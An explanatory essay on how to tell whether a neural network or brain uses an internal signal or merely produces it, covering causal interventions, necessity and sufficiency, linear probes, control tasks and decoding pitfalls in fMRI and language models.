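# How to tell whether a neural network uses an internal signal or merely produces it

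## What it means for a system to use an internal signal

Brains and artificial neural networks contain many signals that an outsider can read. A neuroscientist can tell a good deal about a person's stage of sleep from a voltage trace, and a researcher with access to the inside of a language model can often tell whether the model is about to refuse a request. Neither reading shows whether the system itself uses the signal. The signal may help cause what happens next, or it may be a byproduct with no further effect. Neuroscientists have long argued about which is true of the brain's electric fields and rhythms. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, now face the same problem with the patterns they find inside language models.

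In Nautilus' *Are the Brain's Electromagnetic Fields the Seat of Consciousness?* (2020), the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrated the sceptical view of brain rhythms by comparing them to the sounds of a beating heart. A doctor with a stethoscope can diagnose cardiac conditions from them, but Koch said there is "no evidence that the body exploits these sounds for any function." The obvious test is to silence the sounds and see whether anything else in the body changes, but it is hard to silence a heart valve without altering how it closes. Experiments on the brain face much the same difficulty.

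Koch called the effect of oscillations on neuron firing an open question, but others are less sceptical. György Buzsáki, a collaborator of Koch's, has credited the brain's fields with linking distant regions and helping to form memories, and Pascal Fries holds that synchrony between regions changes how they communicate. (Tam Hunt, who wrote the article, has a stake in the dispute because his own theory of consciousness gives the fields a leading role.) Whether the brain's own currents are an epiphenomenon or a working signal is one of the longest-standing open questions in neuroscience, according to *Open questions on the mechanisms of neuromodulation* (Weiss and Bikson, 2014).

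An internal signal is a *used signal* if changing it, and letting the rest of the system respond as it normally would, changes what the system does next. A signal is a *byproduct*, or *epiphenomenon*, if the system produces it but it has no effect on the behaviour in question. The definition specifies a behaviour because a signal can have no effect on one behaviour and be indispensable for another.

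### The signals in brains and in networks

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, sodium and potassium channels open and close in turn, and a pulse of about a millisecond, called an action potential or *spike*, runs along the cell. At a *synapse*, the junction with another neuron, the spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the receiving cell and raises or lowers its voltage. When Koch refers to the causal actors between neurons, he means spikes and the neurotransmitter they release.

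Neural activity moves charged ions, which changes the electric field in the surrounding tissue. Events near synapses and spikes that many cells fire together appear to contribute most, according to *Processes and measurements* (van Bree, Levenstein and colleagues, 2025). When cells excite and inhibit one another in a loop, their activity tends to rise and fall, and the field rises and falls with it. This repeating pattern is called an *oscillation*. A well-known example is the rhythm of 6 to 10 cycles per second in the rodent hippocampus. Fields that the brain's own activity produces are *endogenous*, and fields that an experimenter applies are *exogenous*.

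The field could influence the neurons that produce it. Such an influence, when it travels through neither synapses nor gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), is called *ephaptic coupling*. Weiss and Bikson trace the term to experiments in which a spike passed between two axons lying side by side in mineral oil. John Eccles once proposed that neurons inhibit each other this way, but he dropped the idea and later won a Nobel Prize for work showing that they do so through chemical synapses. Researchers have since found ephaptic inhibition at the Mauthner cell and at the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. Fields therefore matter in some parts of the nervous system, but researchers dispute how widely they matter and for what.

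The signals in an artificial network are *activations*, the numbers or vectors of numbers that parts of the network compute for a given input. Each layer computes new activations from those of the layer before it. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the *residual stream*. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers, whether or not their weights respond to it, so the stream can carry many signals that later layers don't use.

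A *feature* here is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property, such as the harmfulness of a request. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) found the word also applied to single neurons, parts of circuits, and the entries in the dictionary of a *sparse autoencoder*, a trained tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large stock. They call any subspace of the representation a feature and rely on experiments to determine whether it means anything. This caution is sensible because the researcher chooses the feature's label.

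### Measurement and process, informative and causal

Van Bree and colleagues think that the question of whether brain oscillations are epiphenomenal has no answer as it stands, because "oscillation", "field potential" and "epiphenomenal" each have more than one meaning. They posted a first version of this argument in 2024 under the title *Decoupling Measurements and Processes*. They use two distinctions to break up the question.

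The first distinction is between a measurement and a process. A *local field potential* is the voltage difference between an electrode in brain tissue and a reference electrode somewhere else. Moving the reference electrode changes the recording but not the field in the tissue. The local field potential is thus a measurement, and as a measurement it has no effect on the brain. The electric field is a physical process that goes on with or without an electrode nearby, and it could in principle have effects. The claim that local field potentials are epiphenomenal is therefore trivially true, but it may not tell us anything about fields.

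Experimenters commonly filter a single voltage recording twice, keeping frequencies below about 1,000 cycles per second as the local field potential and frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,000 to find spikes. "Spike" can therefore also mean two things, a sharp deflection in the recording or the event in the cell that normally causes it. Rhythms are even easier to misread. If a subject hears evenly spaced sounds, each sound evokes a response, and the string of responses looks like an oscillation even if nothing in the brain oscillates by itself. One clue to a true oscillator is that the rhythm continues for a cycle or more after the sounds stop.

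The second distinction is between informative and causal. One thing is informative about another if learning the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The first is causal if some possible intervention on it would change the second. Heart sounds, for example, are informative about the valves but, as far as anyone knows, have no significant effect on the body.

Using these terms, van Bree and colleagues assess each link in turn. It is beyond dispute that neural activity causes electric fields. Field potentials are informative about fields, neural activity and behaviour, though many different circuits can produce the same field. The paper gives "a preliminary and tentative yes" to whether fields influence neural activity in turn, based partly on experiments in which applied fields about as strong as the brain's own shift the timing of spikes. It leaves open whether the brain's own fields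 go on to affect behaviour, though there is indirect evidence that they do.

Van Bree and colleagues wrote only about brains, but their distinction between measurement and process also applies to artificial networks. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Its output is a measurement, which no later layer of the network receives. The activation is a process, and later layers may or may not respond to the part of it that the probe picks out. Training the probe on different examples changes its output but not the activation, much as moving the reference electrode changes a recording but not the field.

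The parallel is limited because an electrode picks up a blurred sum of many sources, whereas a researcher can copy every activation in a network exactly. The researcher is instead uncertain about which direction to measure and what that direction does. Sparse autoencoders also complicate the parallel, because they can either measure the process or change it. Reading a feature's strength with one is a measurement. But once a researcher edits that reading and writes the result back into the network, the inserted vector becomes part of the process, and any effect on the output comes from that vector, whatever the feature's label.

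### A network with an idle unit

The smallest example of an informative but unused signal has two hidden units. Let the input x be +1 or −1. Both hidden units copy it, h1 = x and h2 = x, and the output is y = 2h1. A probe on either unit can perfectly recover the input and predict the output, but only h1 feeds into the output.

To show by experiment that a network uses an internal signal, a researcher has to override that signal. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a neural network as a deterministic *structural causal model*, which is a list of equations that each fix one variable from others. The input comes from outside, and the equations determine everything else. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations, for example by setting a neuron to zero or copying in an activation from another run. Setting the signal to a chosen value is usually written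 do(signal := value), and the network then computes everything after the signal as usual.

Intervening to set h1 to −x changes the output from 2x to −2x. Setting h2 to −x, or to any other value, leaves the output at 2x. The network therefore uses h1, while h2 is a byproduct.

Now compare two further networks with the same hidden units and different wiring at the output.

| Wiring | Output in normal running | Output with h1 set to −x | Output with h2 set to −x |
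|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2h1 | 2x | −2x | 2x |
| y = 2h2 | 2x | 2x | −2x |
| y = h1 + h2 | 2x | 0 | 0 |

Without intervention, all three networks have the same activations and outputs for every input. Even a researcher who recorded a million runs of each could not tell them apart without looking at the weights or intervening.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports on transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. In these strings, the most recently opened bracket that is still open, called the "top of the stack", determines which closing bracket may come next. Probes could decode this variable from the activations, along with nesting depth and a measure of distance. The researchers then tested which variables the transformers used. One test involved attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information from one position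 in a text to another. Blocking the attention link to the top of the stack made performance collapse, while removing the residual-stream directions that carried depth and distance hardly changed it. The comparison is not quite like for like, since one intervention cut a connection and the other removed directions. Even so, the transformers barely used depth and distance for the task, although probes could decode both.

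The distinction between using a signal and merely producing it seems less clear in larger models. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) places real language models in an "intermediate causal regime", in which features that look important by correlation are partly causal, and the features that respond most selectively to one property often don't have the largest effect on the output. The third wiring in the table is a simple example of partial use. Reversing either unit brings the output to 0 instead of flipping it to −2x, so neither unit accounts for the output alone.

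Whether a signal looks like a byproduct also depends on where the researcher looks for its effect. Language models learn to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, but they also compute features that seem redundant for that prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced such features to components of the training signal and estimated how much they influence later tokens. A feature may have no effect on the next token but still affect later ones, because later positions can draw on earlier activations through attention. An experimenter who checked only the next token would mistake such a feature for a byproduct.

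### A formal definition, and a test of it

Jalaldoust and Zabeh (2025), in *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality*, define a byproduct in terms of probabilities. They introduce the definition with a debate between two invented neuroscientists, Earl and John. Earl records brain waves and behaviour together and finds that the waves predict the behaviour, or in symbols P(B | W) ≠ P(B). He concludes that waves influence behaviour. John replies that a third factor, which Earl did not record, may drive both, an explanation that fits Earl's recordings equally well.

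One quantity can predict another without affecting it, as the sum of two dice predicts their difference. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, imagine an observer who learns only the sum and the difference of the two numbers. Overall, the difference is 0 one time in six. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if someone misreports the sum as 2, whatever the dice show, the difference is still 0 only one time in six.

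Observational data can even be misleading about the direction of an effect. In another case invented by Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The drug looks helpful because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a symptom associated with natural resistance to the disease. Similarly, a brain rhythm that accompanies good performance could slightly impair it. A lack of correlation doesn't prove a lack of influence either. In another of their cases, treatment and recovery are statistically independent in the records, although treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

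For any causal model, there is another that matches all of its observational data but predicts a different effect for some intervention. Distinguishing between the two takes an experiment or an assumption about how the parts connect, not more recordings of the same kind. Researchers who study neural networks have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they have the whole causal model, in the form of the weights, and can run any intervention on it. Their difficulty is choosing which of the countless possible interventions would help show whether the network uses the signal.

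Jalaldoust and Zabeh's definition compares the two kinds of probability directly. A set of variables Z is epiphenomenal to an outcome Y, given predictors X, if

P(Y | X; do(Z)) = P(Y | X).

The condition is that, among cases with the same X, intervening on Z does not change the distribution of outcomes. In the two-unit network, where X is the input, h2 meets this condition because y stays at 2x whatever value h2 is set to, but h1 does not because setting it to −x changes y.

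Whether a signal counts as epiphenomenal depends on what X contains. Suppose that the network passes its result through one more unit, so that m = 2h1 and y = m, and that X consists of m. Among runs with the same m, intervening on h1 does not change the output, so h1 counts as epiphenomenal. Yet the input reaches the output only through h1. The definition gives this result because X contains the *mediator*, the variable that passes h1's effect to the output. Jalaldoust and Zabeh themselves derive that the waves are epiphenomenal by the definition once X includes all the common causes of waves and behaviour and all the mediators between them.

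Applied consistently, this definition gives strange results. In a plain network where each layer feeds only the next, every earlier signal becomes a byproduct if X includes the whole last hidden layer. In an animal, most of the brain becomes a byproduct of movement if X includes the spikes of the motor neurons. This matters for the dispute over electric fields. Proponents of ephaptic coupling think fields affect behaviour by changing when neurons spike. A definition that holds the spikes fixed would class the field as a byproduct even if their theory were correct.

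The criterion can also make the opposite error and fail to count a signal as epiphenomenal when it has no effect. Suppose a hidden coin flip sets both a wave and a behaviour to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the wave does not influence the behaviour. Let X be an electrode's reading of the wave. In passive recordings, the behaviour is always 1 when X is 1. If the experimenter forces the wave to 1, X is always 1, but the behaviour is 1 only half the time, because X no longer depends on the coin. The two probabilities differ, so the criterion does not count the wave as epiphenomenal.

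Leaving X empty does not solve the problem. Jalaldoust and Zabeh infer from P(B; do(W)) = P(B) that waves have no causal influence on behaviour, but the equality can hold even when such an influence exists. For example, a network could have two independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a hidden unit h that copies the first. Its output is h times the second input. Forcing h to +1 leaves the output at +1 half the time and −1 half the time, as before. Yet reversing h reverses the output on every run, without changing how often each output occurs overall.

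For an artificial network, the sensible choice is to put the full input into X and nothing downstream of the signal. This removes both kinds of error, at least for the inputs and signal values that the researcher tries. It is also why the definition of a used signal lets the rest of the system respond normally. Holding mediators fixed tests whether the signal has some further route to the outcome that avoids them. This is a narrower question than whether the signal is used, but it is the right one for a neuroscientist who wants to know whether fields affect behaviour *other than* through spikes.

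### Three kinds of question about refusal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions like these into a ladder with three rungs, *association*, *intervention* and *counterfactual*. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives the example of a shop whose sales records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is an association. How doubling a price would affect sales is a question about an intervention, and past sales alone cannot answer it, because customers would react to the new price. A counterfactual question is about how a particular past case would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. Bareinboim and colleagues call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining, and prove that evidence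 from a lower rung almost never settles questions on a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state exactly what quantity they are trying to find, what interventions would reveal it, and which rival explanations the evidence does not rule out. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests unless someone uses a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around the model's training.

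| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does setting those activations to a chosen value change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
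| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the jailbreak worked, what change in activations would have led to refusal? | That change would have led to refusal on this run | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

Interpretability researchers often seem to make claims on a higher rung than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. The count depends on which rung they assigned to words like "encodes", and they concede that such words may reflect disciplinary habit more than overreach. Still, a reader who sees "the model encodes refusal in layer 12" has good reason to ask whether anyone intervened on that layer.

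Their treatment of the top rung is more debatable. On their account, copying activations between runs does not by itself answer a counterfactual question, because the answer also needs a structural model of whatever else produced the observed run. For a patient who took an aspirin that is a real obstacle, since no one can rerun the afternoon without the pill. A network is different. On Asiaee's description there is no randomness inside it, and once the input and the intervention are fixed, so is the output. The network *is* the structural model. A researcher can feed in the very prompt on which the jailbreak worked, change one activation, and see what the model would have done. (If the model picks its words at random from the probabilities it computes, the researcher can compare the probabilities.)

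Counterfactuals about concepts remain hard to evaluate. Whether the model would have refused "if it had represented the request as harmful" depends on which change in the activations counts as representing the request as harmful, and rerunning the model can't determine that. Joshi and colleagues list as an open research question when swapping activations coincides with true counterfactual reasoning in transformers. The two seem to coincide nearly always for numbers inside the network, but it is much less clear when they do for concepts.

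### Necessity and sufficiency

Even when an intervention on a signal has a clean effect on a behaviour, we still have to specify whether the signal is necessary or sufficient for it. A signal is *necessary* for a behaviour on a given occasion if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. It is *sufficient* if supplying it, on an occasion when both it and the behaviour were absent, would have produced the behaviour. Bareinboim and colleagues define both as counterfactual probabilities, using the example of an exposure and a disease. The probability of necessity is the chance that a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed well without the exposure. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a healthy, unexposed person would have fallen ill if exposed.

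In the two-unit network with y = 2h1, the unit h1 is necessary and sufficient for a positive output, and h2 is neither. A unit can have only one of these properties if h1 and h2 still equal x but the output is the larger of the two. When the input is −1, forcing h1 to +1 changes the output to +1, so h1 is sufficient. When the input is +1, forcing h1 to −1 leaves the output at +1 because h2 is still +1, so h1 is not necessary. The same is true of h2, although forcing both units to −1 makes the output −1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two, each unit is necessary but not sufficient. Forcing h1 to −1 makes a positive output negative, but when the input is −1, forcing only h1 to +1 leaves the output at −1.

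Removing a signal tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, while adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Joshi and colleagues apply this distinction to *activation patching*, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures the change in output. If patching a set of components changes a behaviour, the experiment shows that changing those components is enough to shift the output on average. It does not show that the behaviour would fail without them or that no other components would have done as well, though papers often report such a result as the discovery of *the* mechanism for the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to patch in both directions, restoring the signal in a run that lacks it and corrupting it in a run that has it. Even this does not establish that the mechanism is unique, because a set of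 components can be both necessary and sufficient while including some that contribute nothing.

The network that outputs the larger of its two units also shows how a null result can mislead. A researcher who tested h1 only by removing it, and only on inputs of +1, would find no effect and might conclude that h1 is a byproduct. But the network does use h1, because changing h1 changes the output whenever the input is −1. A backup unit that stays inactive until another unit fails would produce the same null result for a different reason.

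## What decoding a signal does and does not show

Decoding is the easiest test of an internal signal. The researcher records activity while the system handles many inputs, then checks whether the recordings predict some property of the input or the behaviour. Because the researcher changes nothing inside the system, decoding shows only association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. Researchers often treat accurate predictions as a sign that the system uses what they have decoded, but that inference can fail in several ways.

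### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a language model carries the part of speech of each word. She runs the model on sentences that linguists have already tagged and stores the activation vector h for every word. The model's own weights stay fixed. She then fits a probe that turns each vector into a probability for every possible tag y:

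p(y | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The matrix W has one row per tag. Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation h, with weights from that tag's row, plus a constant from b. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct tag | h), which grows steeply as the probability of the correct tag approaches zero.

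The probe's score is the share of words it tags correctly in sentences not used in training. With only two classes, the probe reduces to a single direction w and chooses between them by the sign of w·h + b. If the property is a number, such as a position in an image, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, ŷ = w·h + b. It is usually scored by R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect.

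### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe has its own parameters and is trained on thousands of labelled examples, so it might score well by learning the task itself, even if the activations do little more than identify the current word. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this *control task*, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

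They tried this on ELMo, an early language model, using the 45 part-of-speech tags of a standard corpus.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe did almost as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about how ELMo organises grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first.

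In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction between a probe that reads a representation and one that learns the task. They argued that if probing is meant to estimate how much information the activations hold about a tag, a researcher should use the most accurate probe available, because a weaker one only underestimates the amount. But processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and it destroys none as long as no two sentences produce identical activations. The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence itself. By this measure, the information is nearly always present, and finding it tells us nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needs a proper definition of how *easy* a property is to extract. Ease of extraction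 is the quantity of interest, and control tasks roughly approximate it.

Researchers still use control tasks, adapting the random labels to whatever shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of about 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

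It is also useful to compare a probe with a predictor given only the input. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict the kinds of upcoming events. The probes beat the base rate for at least four events ahead, but predictors given only the text so far did about as well for everything beyond the next event. Without that comparison, the probe results could have been mistaken for evidence that the models planned four events ahead.

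### Rich activations make almost anything readable

A linear readout can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a large enough set of varied activations, even if the network has learned nothing. This works for the same reason that a weighted sum of enough waves of different frequencies can closely approximate any curve.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt demonstrated this in a simulation. Each input was the two coordinates of a point in a square. A fixed random layer converted them into 256 cosine values, and a small network converted those into a vector of activations. One version of the small network kept its random initial weights. A width of about 100 activations was enough for a linear probe to recover both coordinates from this version almost perfectly.

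Other versions learned to report the coordinates through a linear readout, with or without a penalty on large weights. To tell the networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the regression backwards, predicting the activations from the coordinates. The resulting *reverse R²* is the share of the total variation in the activations that a linear function of the coordinates explains. At a width of 1,024, both trained networks had a forward R² of 1.000, but the reverse R² was 0.9935 with the penalty and 0.7841 without it. For the random network it was about 0.2. They propose that reading a coordinate from a direction in which activations vary little takes large readout weights, so penalising those weights pushes the coordinates into the directions of greatest variation.

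They then tested vision models on artificial scenes with four people and two animals in known positions. A probe recovered the positions from DINOv3, a model pretrained on images, with an average R² of 0.88. A probe on the same architecture with random weights reached 0.33, or 0.66 when the researchers tuned that probe's penalty, so pretraining helped. But the reverse R² was only 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. The positions were therefore easy to decode and accounted for a modest part of the variation in the activations.

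Reverse R² helps correct the idea that a readable property must be one of the main axes of a representation, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses that property. Both trained networks in the simulation use the coordinates, because their outputs are readouts of the coordinates, yet their reverse scores differ by a fifth. If someone attached the fitted probe to the random network as an output layer, that network would use the coordinates too, even though its activations would be unchanged. Whether a network uses a signal depends on the connections after it, which regressions in either direction leave out.

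In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner illustrate this by imagining that someone throws block letters spelling a word into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would infer that the pond represents the word.

### Properties the task did not need

A probe's label may also misdescribe what the probe has found. If harmful requests in the training examples tend to contain violent words, a probe for harmfulness could be detecting vocabulary, and the model could be using vocabulary too. The probe's score would be the same as if it had detected harmfulness. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the binary form of a number could be decoded from its decimal features because one maps systematically onto the other.

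Even when the label is right, the property may have been useless for the task the network was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of models only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with these judgements, because it never varied. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both sets of models for tense.

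Whether a model needed tense made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. For one typical architecture, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time in the model that did not need it and 82.9% in the comparison model. Guessing would give 50%. The pattern was the same for the grammatical number of subjects and objects. Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and about equal for the two kinds of model.

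They also built a task that earlier training could not influence. The inputs were strings of letters, and the model had to say whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted a c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less of this information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

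Ravichander and colleagues showed that a model can encode a property it doesn't need, but this doesn't establish that the property is a mere byproduct. A model that never needed tense in training may still respond to tense when it is first given a sentence in the present. To show that the property has no effect, they would have had to change it inside the model and watch the output. Researchers developed methods for this purpose, including amnesic probing, which deletes the decoded information and measures the change in behaviour.

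### Decoding in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had already dealt with much of this. In a typical functional MRI experiment, a person looks at pictures while a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers choose a region, train a linear classifier on the pattern across its voxels in some of the scanning runs, and test it on the rest. If the classifier does better than chance, the region carries information about the pictures.

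Many researchers go further and conclude that the region *represents* what the classifier decoded. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this inference "the decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false. Their best evidence comes from the primary visual cortex, V1, where the right answer is largely known from other methods. Neurons there respond to the orientation of edges, and classifiers can decode orientation from V1. However, neurons with similar preferences sit in columns about 2 millimetres across in humans, and a typical voxel is larger, so the classifier cannot simply be decoding orientation from individual columns. It may be picking up an uneven sampling of columns, a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or responses to the outer edges of the stimulus. The classifier may therefore rely on a pattern in the data that the brain does not use, even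 when the brain uses the decoded property.

Most neurons in area MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with less than half in V1. Yet one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT+. Ranking the two regions by decoding accuracy would therefore give the wrong order for the share of their neurons that respond to direction.

Defenders of the dictum point out that a linear classifier does roughly what a neuron does when it sums its inputs, so a neuron could read whatever the classifier can. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier will use any difference it finds between conditions. The fact that a neuron could compute the same sum is not evidence that one does. This reply also applies to language models, since a unit in the next layer starts from a weighted sum too. The mystery about V1 applies less to them, because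 a probe on a network reads the same numbers that the next layer receives.

One improvement is to test whether the decoded signal also predicts behaviour. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018) did this in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*. They moved a small window across the whole brain scan to map where a classifier could decode an object's category. They then tested at which of those locations the same classifier could predict how people categorised the objects. Category was decodable throughout the visual brain, but only some of those locations predicted behaviour, most strongly the anterior ventral temporal cortex.

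This narrows the candidates considerably and is a better reason than decoding alone to suspect that a signal is used, but it is still a correlation. Ritchie and colleagues had objected that a brain region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without being read out itself. The idle unit h2 is an example of this in the two-unit network.

### Accuracy and causal effect in language models

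Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, measured both decoding accuracy and causal effect in the same experiment. They studied pairs in which a "child" belongs to a "parent", such as Paris and France, or Lionel Messi and soccer player. For each parent, they estimated a direction in the space of the child's activations. *Accuracy* is how often the direction that best matches a child's activation is its parent's. *Causality* is how often replacing one parent's direction with another's makes the new parent more probable than the original. For example, in the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation of "Paris" and added the direction for Germany at every layer. The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

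Each cell below gives accuracy, then causality.

| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
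| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

In the organisms column, the parent is slightly easier to decode from Qwen3 14B than from Llama 3.1 8B, but the edits succeed 12% of the time in Qwen and 53% in Llama. For research topics, the edits rarely succeed in any of the four models. A researcher could not have predicted either result from the accuracy scores.

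The controls make noise an unlikely explanation for these numbers. When the researchers shuffled the parents at test time, accuracy fell below 0.02 in every model. Random directions of the same length changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer as intended about 0.1% of the time, compared with 56% for the estimated directions. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each model, with causality counting for half of the tuning target, so Qwen3 14B was not tested with settings chosen for Llama.

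Qwen3 14B may still use what it knows about organisms. Sakata and colleagues kept only items that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so the knowledge reaches the output somehow. The low score applies only to these particular directions and this way of editing them. Later layers may respond to a different direction from the one that lets a researcher read the parent.

A rough check on whether later layers respond to a direction is possible without any edit. For each input, a researcher can compute the gradient g of the model's prediction error, which shows how the error would change if the activation h moved slightly in any direction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, took the directions U that a probe uses and computed what share of the gradient falls within them:

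share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

They compared this share with what random directions would capture, and subtracted the same quantity for a probe trained on a control task. Across 19 stages in the training of two small models, decodability usually rose and then levelled off. The gradient measure often behaved quite differently. For parts of speech, it peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above zero, while the tags remained easy to decode. So a property can stay just as easy to decode while the model's error becomes relatively less sensitive to it. But gradients only describe very small changes, so a low share does not prove that a large change would have no effect.

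### What probes are good for

Probes are still useful. Ravichander and colleagues observed that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. If all of a property's influence on the output has to pass through the probed activations, no later computation can track the property better than the best possible probe on those activations. If that probe does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the property from that point on.

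Failure to decode a property rules out its use only under demanding conditions. In a transformer, attention can fetch information from earlier positions in the text, so a null result at one position does not show that the information is unavailable there. The type of probe also matters. If a linear probe fails, no weighted sum of the activations gives the property, so the next layer cannot read it out linearly, but the network might still calculate it over several steps. In brain studies, the scanner can also miss information that neurons carry. Single neurons in certain face-selective areas of the macaque strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing, yet Ritchie and colleagues report that a classifier could not decode identity from fMRI in those areas.

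A probe can also score poorly because the researcher chose the wrong property to decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored only 62–75%. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the score rose to 99%. A piece's colour follows from whose piece it is and whose turn it is, but a weighted sum cannot combine those two facts. A researcher who had tested only for black and white might have concluded that the network kept no good record of the board.

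Probes are also a quick way to choose which signals to test with interventions. Fitting one takes only stored activations and a simple regression, so a researcher can scan every layer for dozens of properties and intervene only on the best candidates. In Sakata and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, the method that decoded best also steered best. It scored 0.75 for accuracy and 0.56 for causality, compared with 0.55 and 0.35 for a standard linear classifier and 0.40 and 0.16 for simple averaging. But probe scores do not reliably identify the most important units. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, grouped the units of four image classifiers by how selectively and how strongly they responded to a class of image. The groups with the best probe scores only partly overlapped with those whose removal did the most damage, which tended to be both selective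 and highly active. Choosing units by probe score would have found some important ones, along with many whose removal did little damage.

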